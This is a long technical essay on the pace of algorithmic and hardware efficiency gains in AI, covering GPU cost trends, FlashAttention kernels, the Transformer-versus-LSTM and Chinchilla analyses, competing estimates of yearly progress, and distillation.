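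By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a gain of about 49 per cent a year over nine years. Without the fivefold gain from tensor cores, the rate would have been about 25 per cent a year. A forecaster who treated tensor cores as a one-off would have expected roughly that rate afterwards. The measured rate from 2023 to 2025 was about twice as high, and the bottom of its uncertainty range was 36 per cent.

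However, some of the recent growth may be hard to repeat. The GB300 uses the same generation of chip as the B300, whose 4-bit arithmetic is unusually fast. Adjusting for the length of numbers does not remove this advantage, which probably makes the GB300 look about 1.5 times better than it would at 8 bits. The estimate also covers only three years, and more than half of the money in its last quarter was spent on the GB300.

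Growth was also very uneven. Operations per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. This pattern is what one would expect if efficiency gains come in a recurring series, although these bursts follow the release dates of new products.

All these figures are peak speeds from specification sheets. The share of the peak that a training run can use depends on the kernels, and the peak is harder to use on new chips.

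### Attention kernels on changing chips

The best-documented kernel work since Chau's cut-off concerns attention, the operation a language model uses to compare each token in a text with the others. The standard code wrote a large table of intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and then read it back. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention, which works through the table in tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory and produces the same result. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention ran two to three times faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

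Chetlur and colleagues had described working in tiles for matrix multiplication eight years before FlashAttention. To that extent, FlashAttention used a known idea to remove existing inefficiency. But hardware trends had also increased that inefficiency. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic rose about 32 per cent a year faster than the speed at which chips could read their main memory, which compounds to a 17-fold difference over ten years. As a result, a kernel that kept the arithmetic units busy on an older chip can, unchanged, leave them waiting for data most of the time on a newer one.

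The software company Modular reports that FlashAttention-3, from 2024, was up to twice as fast as its predecessor and reached 75 per cent of the peak performance of NVIDIA's H100. If this improvement counts as an easy one, it contradicts the claim that easy kernel gains were over by 2023.

FlashAttention-3 did not run on Blackwell chips because, as PyTorch's developers explain, they no longer had the tensor-core instruction it relied on. FlashAttention-4, from 2026, restored fast attention on the new chips. It reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71 per cent of the new chip's peak, compared with 740 trillion for version 3 on the H100. The kernel's speed had risen 2.2-fold and the chip's peak 2.3-fold. As in Byrnes's example of regained capacity, the new work only brought the kernel back to about the same share of the peak, so forecasters should not count it on top of the chip's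 own gain.

On Blackwell, a kernel at 71 per cent of peak can become at most 1.4 times faster. By September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah had obtained part of that gain, mainly by removing repeated corrections to the kernel's running totals (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, 2026). On FlashAttention-4's 24 tests, their version was 7.3 per cent faster on average. It was 13 per cent faster at one kind of forward pass and 1.5 per cent slower at another.

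The gains of two- to threefold, then up to twofold, then 7 per cent come from different chips and baselines, so they don't clearly show a decline. Kernel work on a single chip has a ceiling, as Chau says, but the next chip may again require new code. Over several generations, the work is closer to maintenance, which engineers have to repeat to benefit from the chips' rising peak performance.

A faster kernel also speeds up only its own part of the work. If attention takes a third of the training time and becomes three times faster, the whole run becomes about 1.3 times faster.

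### Training code that an AI system speeds up

The reader who asked Chau for his argument also expected AI programming assistants to learn to optimise kernels, which would remove the disadvantage new algorithms have against older ones with well-tuned code. Since then, AI systems have become very good at a related task.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company gives each new version of its AI model, Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

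Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. If the faster code does the same arithmetic on the same chip, the original code must have used less than 2 per cent of the chip's peak, since otherwise a 52-fold gain would exceed that peak. Claude may also have reduced the amount of arithmetic, but then the original code was doing arithmetic it did not need.

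Suppose one program uses 1 per cent of a chip's peak and another uses 75 per cent. Making the first program 52 times faster brings it to 52 per cent, which is still slower than the second program was originally. Raising the second program from 75 to 80 per cent makes it only 1.07 times faster, but reaches a speed that nobody could reach before. Leading AI companies train their models with code much more like the second program, so only the 7 per cent gain would make their training cheaper.

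The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold shows rapid progress in Claude's programming ability, because each version worked on the same task. The slack was already there in May 2025, but the earlier model could not find most of it. The comparison with people is less certain, because Anthropic ran the test on its own product and does not report what a skilled person could achieve in several weeks.

If this ability carries over to kernels for new operations and new chips, the slow period that Chau described will shorten. Researchers could try an unusual network design without first spending months on low-level code, which might lead to more gains in algorithmic efficiency.

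## The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction

Better chips and code made each operation cheaper, while two changes in language modelling reduced the number of operations needed for training. Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, and researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By one estimate, the Transformer reduced the operations needed 352-fold for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, eight times the 44-fold gain in image classification. The reduction was far smaller for small models.

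### How a Transformer differs from an LSTM

Before 2017, most neural language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, gates control how much of the summary to keep and what to add. Any information used later has to stay in the summary through every step in between.

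Attention gives a Transformer direct access to all the earlier tokens instead of a summary of them, so it can use a word from 800 tokens ago as easily as the previous word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but predicted later tokens less accurately.

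A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM must process them one after another, which leaves much of a GPU idle. The Transformer therefore uses hardware more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't measure. But the computation needed for attention roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length.

### What the Chinchilla paper corrected

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how the loss of a Transformer falls as training compute grows. In their fit, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4 per cent, so a small difference in loss can represent a large difference in compute.

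Kaplan and his colleagues then calculated how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. For every tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained to test their result. They found that model and text should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each adjustable number. With a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion adjustable numbers and 43 billion tokens of text, while the corrected rule gives about 10 billion adjustable numbers and 210 billion tokens.

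The error mattered little while training runs were small. According to a formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule used 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times as much at 10²⁴. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that this is partly why nobody corrected the rule sooner. Finding the mistake also took many expensive runs.

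Kaplan and colleagues were trying to get the most out of each unit of compute, so indifference to efficiency can't explain the error. Fixing it still produced only a one-time gain, because developers can switch to the right balance only once.

### Small refinements to the Transformer

Researchers have kept modifying the Transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues measured the value of these changes with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system and leave the rest alone. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced a newer component with an older one, tried several learning rates and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

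| Newer component | Saving over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of a simpler rule for adjusting the model's numbers | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44-fold |
| A newer formula inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler method of rescaling | 1.09-fold |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05-fold |

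Multiplying these savings overstates their combined effect. Based on separate tests, the researchers expected restoring four older components at once to make a 3.55-fold difference, but they found only 1.33-fold. Their explanation is that components suit one another, so an old one performs worse in a modern model than in its original setting. The whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold saving at this scale, although the separate results implied 21.7-fold.

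For changes that are hard to test in small models, Gundlach and colleagues relied on other studies. They put the saving from better training text at about threefold and from better ways of splitting text into tokens at 1.6-fold. They allowed up to twofold for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. Multiplying all the savings together gives about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate, which Anson Ho and colleagues based on the published results of many models, is 290 times as large.

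### Why a saving can grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues propose that much of the gap arises because their tests used tiny networks, while the earlier estimate applied to large ones. To check this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design's best loss at each level of compute.

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers put this floor at 1.9. For a training compute of *C* FLOP, their curves for the loss above the floor are:

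- LSTM: 39.7 / *C*^0.067
- Modern Transformer: 86.2 / *C*^0.093

The exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, determine how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. A tenfold increase in compute reduces the Transformer's loss above the floor by 19 per cent and the LSTM's by 14 per cent. The LSTM needs a 24-fold increase to achieve the same 19 per cent reduction, so the Transformer's compute saving grows by a factor of 2.4 each time its own compute grows tenfold.

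| Transformer's budget | Loss above the floor | LSTM's budget for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 15-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.78 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200-fold |

The Transformer is the same in both rows, with no new idea added. Its saving grows more than 200-fold because the budget is a million times larger. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would be the same at every budget.

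Most refinements seem to come close to that. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, and changing the rule for adjusting the model's parameters barely changed the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) had already reported that two quite different recurrent designs improved at almost exactly the same rate when trained on more text. Changes that alter the exponent may therefore be rare.

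These gains are also easy to miss in small experiments. The LSTM and Transformer curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below the range of the experiments. If the curves hold that far down, an LSTM would do better than a Transformer with any smaller compute budget, and a researcher who tested both designs only on very small networks would have seen no reason to switch.

### Where the gains of 2012 to 2023 came from

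Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the compute budget for 2023. Because the savings multiply together, they compare logarithms, which amounts to counting doublings.

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72 per cent |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16 per cent |
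| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12 per cent |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100 per cent |

This leaves a 6.5-fold gap with the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better text, better tokenizers and many small innovations might explain the gap, as might errors in the exponents.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the total gain was about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which would yield a 32-fold gain in ten years. For someone training small models, algorithms may have improved more slowly than hardware.

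The total gain has changed considerably between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the latest revision. The share of the gains due to the two big changes has varied less. In its summary of an earlier version, MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the research, put that share at 91 per cent for a larger budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 88 per cent in the latest revision.

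### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest models in the experiments used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated along the same curves to budgets about 100,000 times larger. Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the result over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25 per cent narrower or wider, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over eleven years ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. In every variant, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain.

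The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001. A bigger worry is that the LSTMs may not have been as well tuned as the Transformers. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale up LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version. But they trained the LSTM on stretches of only 32 tokens, following a 2017 recipe, and the Transformer on stretches of 128. Better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap.

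Translation offers a rough check at a larger scale. At the compute the Transformer used to match Seq2Seq, an LSTM system, the curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply a saving of about 54-fold, close to the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since the tasks and measures differ. Compared with GNMT, a 2016 LSTM system that already used a form of attention, the Transformer's saving was only ninefold, so part of the gain since 2012 came from improvements to recurrent networks before the Transformer replaced them.

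Research on speech recognition supports the direction of the effect but suggests it is smaller. Droppo and Elibol's *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) also found that LSTMs did better at small sizes and that Transformers improved faster with compute. The exponents were 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 1.5, not 2.4. Between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP, the saving would grow about 12-fold instead of more than 200-fold.

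Small experiments are not necessarily misleading. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that Transformers with only two layers, reading 100 tokens at a time, reproduced several essential results about how language models improve with scale. This is some reassurance about the Transformer's curve, but not about the LSTM's exponent, which is the one in doubt.

Results from a newer recurrent network also make it less clear how much of the Transformer's advantage came from abandoning recurrence. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in 672 training runs with compute budgets of up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. At every budget tested, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best Transformer. This is probably because the compute xLSTM needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text, which leaves more of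 the budget for a larger model.

This comparison has weaknesses too. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and they trained both designs with a recipe derived from one for xLSTM. If the result holds, something other than recurrence held the old LSTMs back. But xLSTM includes ideas from after 2017, so the result does not show that better tuning alone could have made the LSTM of 2012 competitive.

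### The choice of baseline

When an efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured pace of progress depends on which older method is the reference. Suppose developers adopt mixture-of-experts Transformers and then only increase their compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

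Both measurements are correct, but they compare different things. An LSTM would need an ever larger multiple of the compute to match the newest model. A developer who already uses Transformers gets no extra benefit from this growing gap, because the Transformer's own curve already includes the faster fall in loss. A forecaster who starts from today's Transformers and adds the growing advantage over LSTMs would count the same improvement twice.

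Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much the estimated gain can depend on the compute budget. An earlier version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues implied a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 as budgets grew, or a doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of it came from a single step, the switch to the Transformer.

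Mixture-of-experts models may save more compute than the twofold figure in these estimates. Forethought cites one study that finds a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and another that finds a 20-fold saving at only 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the saving keeps growing with compute. In the LessWrong discussion *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a reader cites further experiments that suggest a threefold saving when each token uses one-eighth of the model and a sixfold saving when it uses one thirty-second. The reader argues that many comparisons understate the benefit because these models need more text than ordinary ones to perform at their best. If the higher estimates are right, mixture-of-experts is another large step.

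A measure based on loss also misses much of the benefit of better training text. The cost of matching GPT-2 on tests of knowledge and reasoning has fallen roughly 600-fold since 2019. Byrnes guesses that better text contributed a factor of eight, cheaper hardware six, better learning algorithms five and faster code 2.5. He did not check this breakdown in detail, but if it is roughly right, better text contributed more than better learning algorithms over those seven years.

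### Did a gain like that of 2012 come again?

A gain of similar size came again five years later. Forethought reports an extrapolated saving of about 91-fold at the amount of compute researchers used to introduce the Transformer. Even if the true saving was closer to the ninefold one over GNMT, that is a large gain for one year. By comparison, image classifiers took seven years to improve 44-fold.

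The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction count against the one-off reading because neither gain came from researchers starting to care about efficiency. By 2017, Google had designed its own chips for neural networks and was running large LSTM systems that it had strong reasons to make cheaper. The Transformer's designers wanted faster training, but they needed a new design to achieve it. The rule that Chinchilla corrected came from people who already wanted to save compute, and correcting it required new measurements.

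Whether the series is declining is harder to judge. At the 2023 compute budget, the Transformer was worth 8.5 doublings and the Chinchilla correction 1.9, which looks like a steep fall. Byrnes estimates that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 per cent a year. One LessWrong reader suggests that returns are already diminishing once the two big changes are set aside. Another takes the opposite view and asks what a third change of that kind might do. Two changes are too few to show which reader is right, and their sizes vary with the compute budget. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the Chinchilla correction is worth about 18-fold.

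The record suggests long periods of small refinements separated by rare large steps. It also suggests that forecasts of algorithmic efficiency should depend on forecasts of compute. If compute budgets stopped growing, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too, and researchers would find it harder to recognise the next improvement that helps only in large training runs.

Growing budgets have the opposite effect. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would stand out at once, because it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. More compute makes designs like this easier to notice and may make new ones worthwhile. But nobody knows how many remain to be found, and past efficiency gains are a poor guide to the size of those that only larger budgets would reveal.

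## Language models since 2023: is the pace falling?

The estimated 22,000-fold gain in language models is an extrapolation from a steady yearly rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, obtained the rate by fitting a formula to published results, and no saving in their data reached 10,000-fold. Later estimates range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured, rather than from an acceleration in progress.

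### A formula fitted to 231 models

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. About 231 came with the details the method needs, which are the model's loss, its date, its size and the amount of text its developers trained it on. The researchers then fitted variants of this formula:

*L* = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

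*L* is the loss, *N* the effective size of the model and *D* the effective amount of training text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants estimated from the data. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for image classifiers, "effective" means adjusted for better methods, and the adjustment grows at a constant rate each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text, so the two rates of improvement combine. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

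The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold gain a year (range 1.8 to 6.3). The ten best versions together give a similar halving time of 7.8 months but a wider interval (1.5 to 17.6 months).

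The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason step by step. It also cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of better training text.

### When better laboratories choose different scales

The formula assumes that the quality of a laboratory's methods depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year, and that each chooses how much to scale up after seeing how good its methods are.

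If a laboratory with unusually good methods uses less text because it expects to beat its rivals anyway, its models do well on little text, which makes extra text look almost useless in the fit. The fit then attributes the improvement of models over the years to time, the only other variable, and the estimated rate of progress is too high. If instead the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most text, the fit overestimates the benefit of text and underestimates the rate of progress.

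Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 per cent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between quality and the amount of text gave an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93 per cent.

There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. They estimated the exponent β at about 0.04, but controlled experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that their estimate is about nine times too high. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill accepts that the two figures could differ for many reasons.

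A ninefold correction to the whole estimate would leave growth of about 12 per cent a year, or a 3.4-fold gain over eleven years. This is too low, since the Transformer alone was nine times as efficient as GNMT, its strongest LSTM rival in translation. Some correction may still be needed. Anson Ho accepts the criticism in his review for Epoch AI and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

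### What the later estimates measure

One later estimate still measures progress in training compute, but uses test performance instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The scale allows comparisons between two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

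To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, the researchers needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. On average, capability in these families rose by 0.168 units for each unit of log compute. Among the leading models, better methods added 0.297 units a year at fixed compute. Dividing the second figure by the first and taking the exponential implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The result depends heavily on the choice of family. It is about fourfold using Llama 2 alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1 alone. Including the statistical error, the estimate ranges from one (no progress) to 50.

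*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the price of inference, the running of a finished model, changed from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper then considers only open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. With the fall in hardware prices also removed, a gain of about threefold a year remained.

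*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figure. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a series of levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less training compute, then fitted a line through them. The median reduction in training compute across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

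| Estimate | Quantity that falls | Period | Gain a year | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | Algorithms and some better text, but no post-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability | Up to 2025 | 6-fold | Algorithms, data and some post-training, including reasoning |
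| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model at a given score, without hardware gains | 2024–2025 | 3-fold | Algorithms, data, distillation and reasoning |
| Scher | Training compute to match an existing model | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | All of these, but not the cost of longer reasoning |

Training a model can become more efficient while running it becomes more expensive, as happened with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But each answer cost more, because the newer model wrote out long chains of reasoning first and the price per token was similar.

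Scher also distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress, the extra capability that better methods give the most advanced models at a fixed compute budget. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and learn from the outputs of stronger models, whereas the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. Estimates of catch-up progress are therefore well suited to judging how soon a small group could afford today's capabilities, but they are a poor basis for forecasting the next record.

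The measured pace also depends on the chosen level of performance, as it does for image classifiers. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of models in the top range of scores on a graduate-level science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range.

### Do wasteful models explain the highest figure?

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped to write *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that Scher's result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any later model, he said, would look like a big improvement on them. He proposed separate figures for catching up with inefficient models and with efficient ones.

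Scher removed both models and repeated the analysis. The average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, though he still considered the fall in the average significant for so few data points.

His worry about wasteful starting points does apply to one level, a score of 45. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, though nobody had made a major discovery in between. The fitted rate at this level was 30,000-fold a year, or about 3,300-fold without Grok 3. A few extreme levels like this pull up the average, so the median of 16-fold is the safer figure.

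Shah gave other reasons to think that even the median is too high. Developers increasingly tune models for popular benchmarks, and some test questions leak into training text. Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to inference, where Scher does not count it. Both nevertheless agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. Scher predicted that by September 2026, matching a DeepSeek model released a year earlier would take 20 times less compute, and Shah predicted about 13 times less.

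### Byrnes's breakdown

If efficiency rises several-fold a year, researchers should be able to identify the improvements responsible. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Steven Byrnes sorts the improvements into five groups and finds that few of them amount to steady progress in algorithms.

| Group | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, rules for adjusting the model | Less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
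| Longer texts | Ways to store less about each earlier token | Very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster kernels, shorter number formats | Constant work with a ceiling |
| Training data | Text by paid experts, filtering, distillation | Large, especially for inference |
| New kinds of training | Human feedback, step-by-step reasoning | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

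Byrnes reached the tenfold figure for the first group by multiplying three rough guesses: threefold for mixture-of-experts models, 1.5-fold for five smaller changes that Gundlach and his colleagues examined, and twofold for methods they did not examine. His first version put the total at three- to fivefold. He raised it after a reader listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that nobody had included. He could presumably raise it again if readers point out more omissions.

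The same reader gave evidence for the limit on hardware optimisation. Large training runs used about 30 per cent of their chips' capacity in 2019, 46 per cent in a 2022 Google run, and between 38 and 55 per cent in several runs in 2024 and 2025. Engineers worked hard throughout, but the share less than doubled in six years.

Byrnes attributes the 8-month halving time mainly to the Transformer's growing advantage as developers increased their compute. Another reader doubted this because the data since 2018 include models from different dates trained with different amounts of compute. If newer models did no better than older ones with the same compute, the reader argued, the fit should show no progress. The reader conceded that date and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Byrnes answered that he was only warning that the result is easy to misread,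 not accusing anyone of a mistake.

The share of the progress that comes from data is harder to settle. A reader claimed that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. The reader credited better algorithms. Byrnes thought better text was at least as likely, since DeepMind had trained Gopher on a collection with some 20 times as much text from books. Either way, a tenfold advantage for the older model is hard to reconcile with any formula in which quality depends only on the date.

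Ho reaches a similar view by starting from the total gain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At a gain of tenfold a year, his best guess for all training including post-training, it would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. In the review for Epoch AI, he suggests that better data accounts for most of the gap and that the advantage of a few older ideas, which grows with scale, accounts for much of the rest, though he is not sure the numbers add up. He also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but a growing advantage from scale cannot.

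### Distillation: a single invention with repeated benefits

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and took 3 per cent of the compute. Byrnes proposes distillation as the main reason the cost of inference keeps falling threefold a year, although the basic method had to be invented only once and so should be a good example of a one-off gain.

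A reader of his post objected that small models suddenly become much better when developers first adopt distillation, but that small and large models should improve together from then on. For instance, the gap between Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash and its large Gemini 2.5 Pro is presumably about the same as the gap between the two Gemini 3 models that replaced them. On this view, distillation contributes nothing after the first jump unless somebody improves the method.

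Byrnes suggested to the reader that a small model of fixed size should turn out better if it is distilled from a newer and better large model than from an older one. A 40-billion-parameter model distilled from the newer model might then match a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from the older one, and would cost less to run. The reader accepted this for models of a fixed size, but thought part of the gain should count as algorithmic if the small model learned from the larger one's written reasoning.

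Their positions are compatible. The advantage of a distilled model over an undistilled one of the same date may well stay constant, as the reader said. The cost of reaching a fixed score still falls every year, because the large models keep improving and distillation transfers some of that improvement to smaller models. This repeated benefit therefore depends on continued investment in better large models. Without it, distillation would soon stop lowering the cost of matching an old score, even though everyone would still know how to do it.

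Distillation also makes training look more efficient than it is, because analysts usually count only the small model's compute. If the large model took 10²⁵ FLOP and the small one 3 per cent of that, the recorded saving is 33-fold, but the developer who trained both used 3 per cent more compute than the large model alone took. Distillation also does little to help set new records, since it needs a better model to start from, although Ho thinks that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

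Distillation cannot be the whole explanation for fast progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models and still estimates a sixfold efficiency gain per year, and including them makes little difference. This check is imperfect because companies often do not disclose which of their models are distilled.

### Comparing earlier and later years

Three of the studies allow some comparison between periods.

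| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 | Slightly faster afterwards in most cases, and much faster after the start of 2017 |
| Scher | All models since March 2023, and only those since July 2024 | Median 16-fold and 17-fold a year; average 57-fold and 71-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability of the best models before and after April 2024 | 0.35 units a year, then 0.69 |

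None of these studies shows a fall in the pace. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues is the most relevant to what happened after the first years of deep learning, and it is evidence against a steep decline after the Transformer. But it included few models from before 2017, and Ho and colleagues warn that their test could miss a modest change. Scher's two sets of models overlap, so his similar figures for them are only weak evidence that the pace held steady.

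The jump in April 2024 is larger, but it is a jump in capability, which also rises when developers spend more on compute. If training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year throughout, that alone would have added roughly 0.25 units a year. The remainder would have risen from 0.10 to 0.44 units, or from less than twofold a year to about 13-fold. These figures carry all the uncertainty of relying on the three Llama families. The jump itself is also doubtful, because it fell just short of the researchers' own threshold for an acceleration, and their method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

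Part of the later growth also came from spending more on inference. Every model that set a new record on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which uses more compute to answer each question. *The Price of Progress* reports that scores on the graduate-level science test rose only about half as fast at a constant cost of running the test. If the same applied to the whole scale, progress at a fixed running cost after April 2024 would be about as fast as total progress had been before. Reasoning still made training more efficient, by about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests according to Ho, but developers can make this change of method only once.

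One hint of a slowdown comes from prices. An earlier study by Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, compared with five- to tenfold in *The Price of Progress*. The earlier study's data began in 2023 or before, and Gundlach and his co-authors suggest that change may be unusually rapid in the first years of a new technology. But they also included many more models and counted all the tokens each model used, whereas Cottier compared prices per token, so the dates alone cannot explain the difference between the two results.

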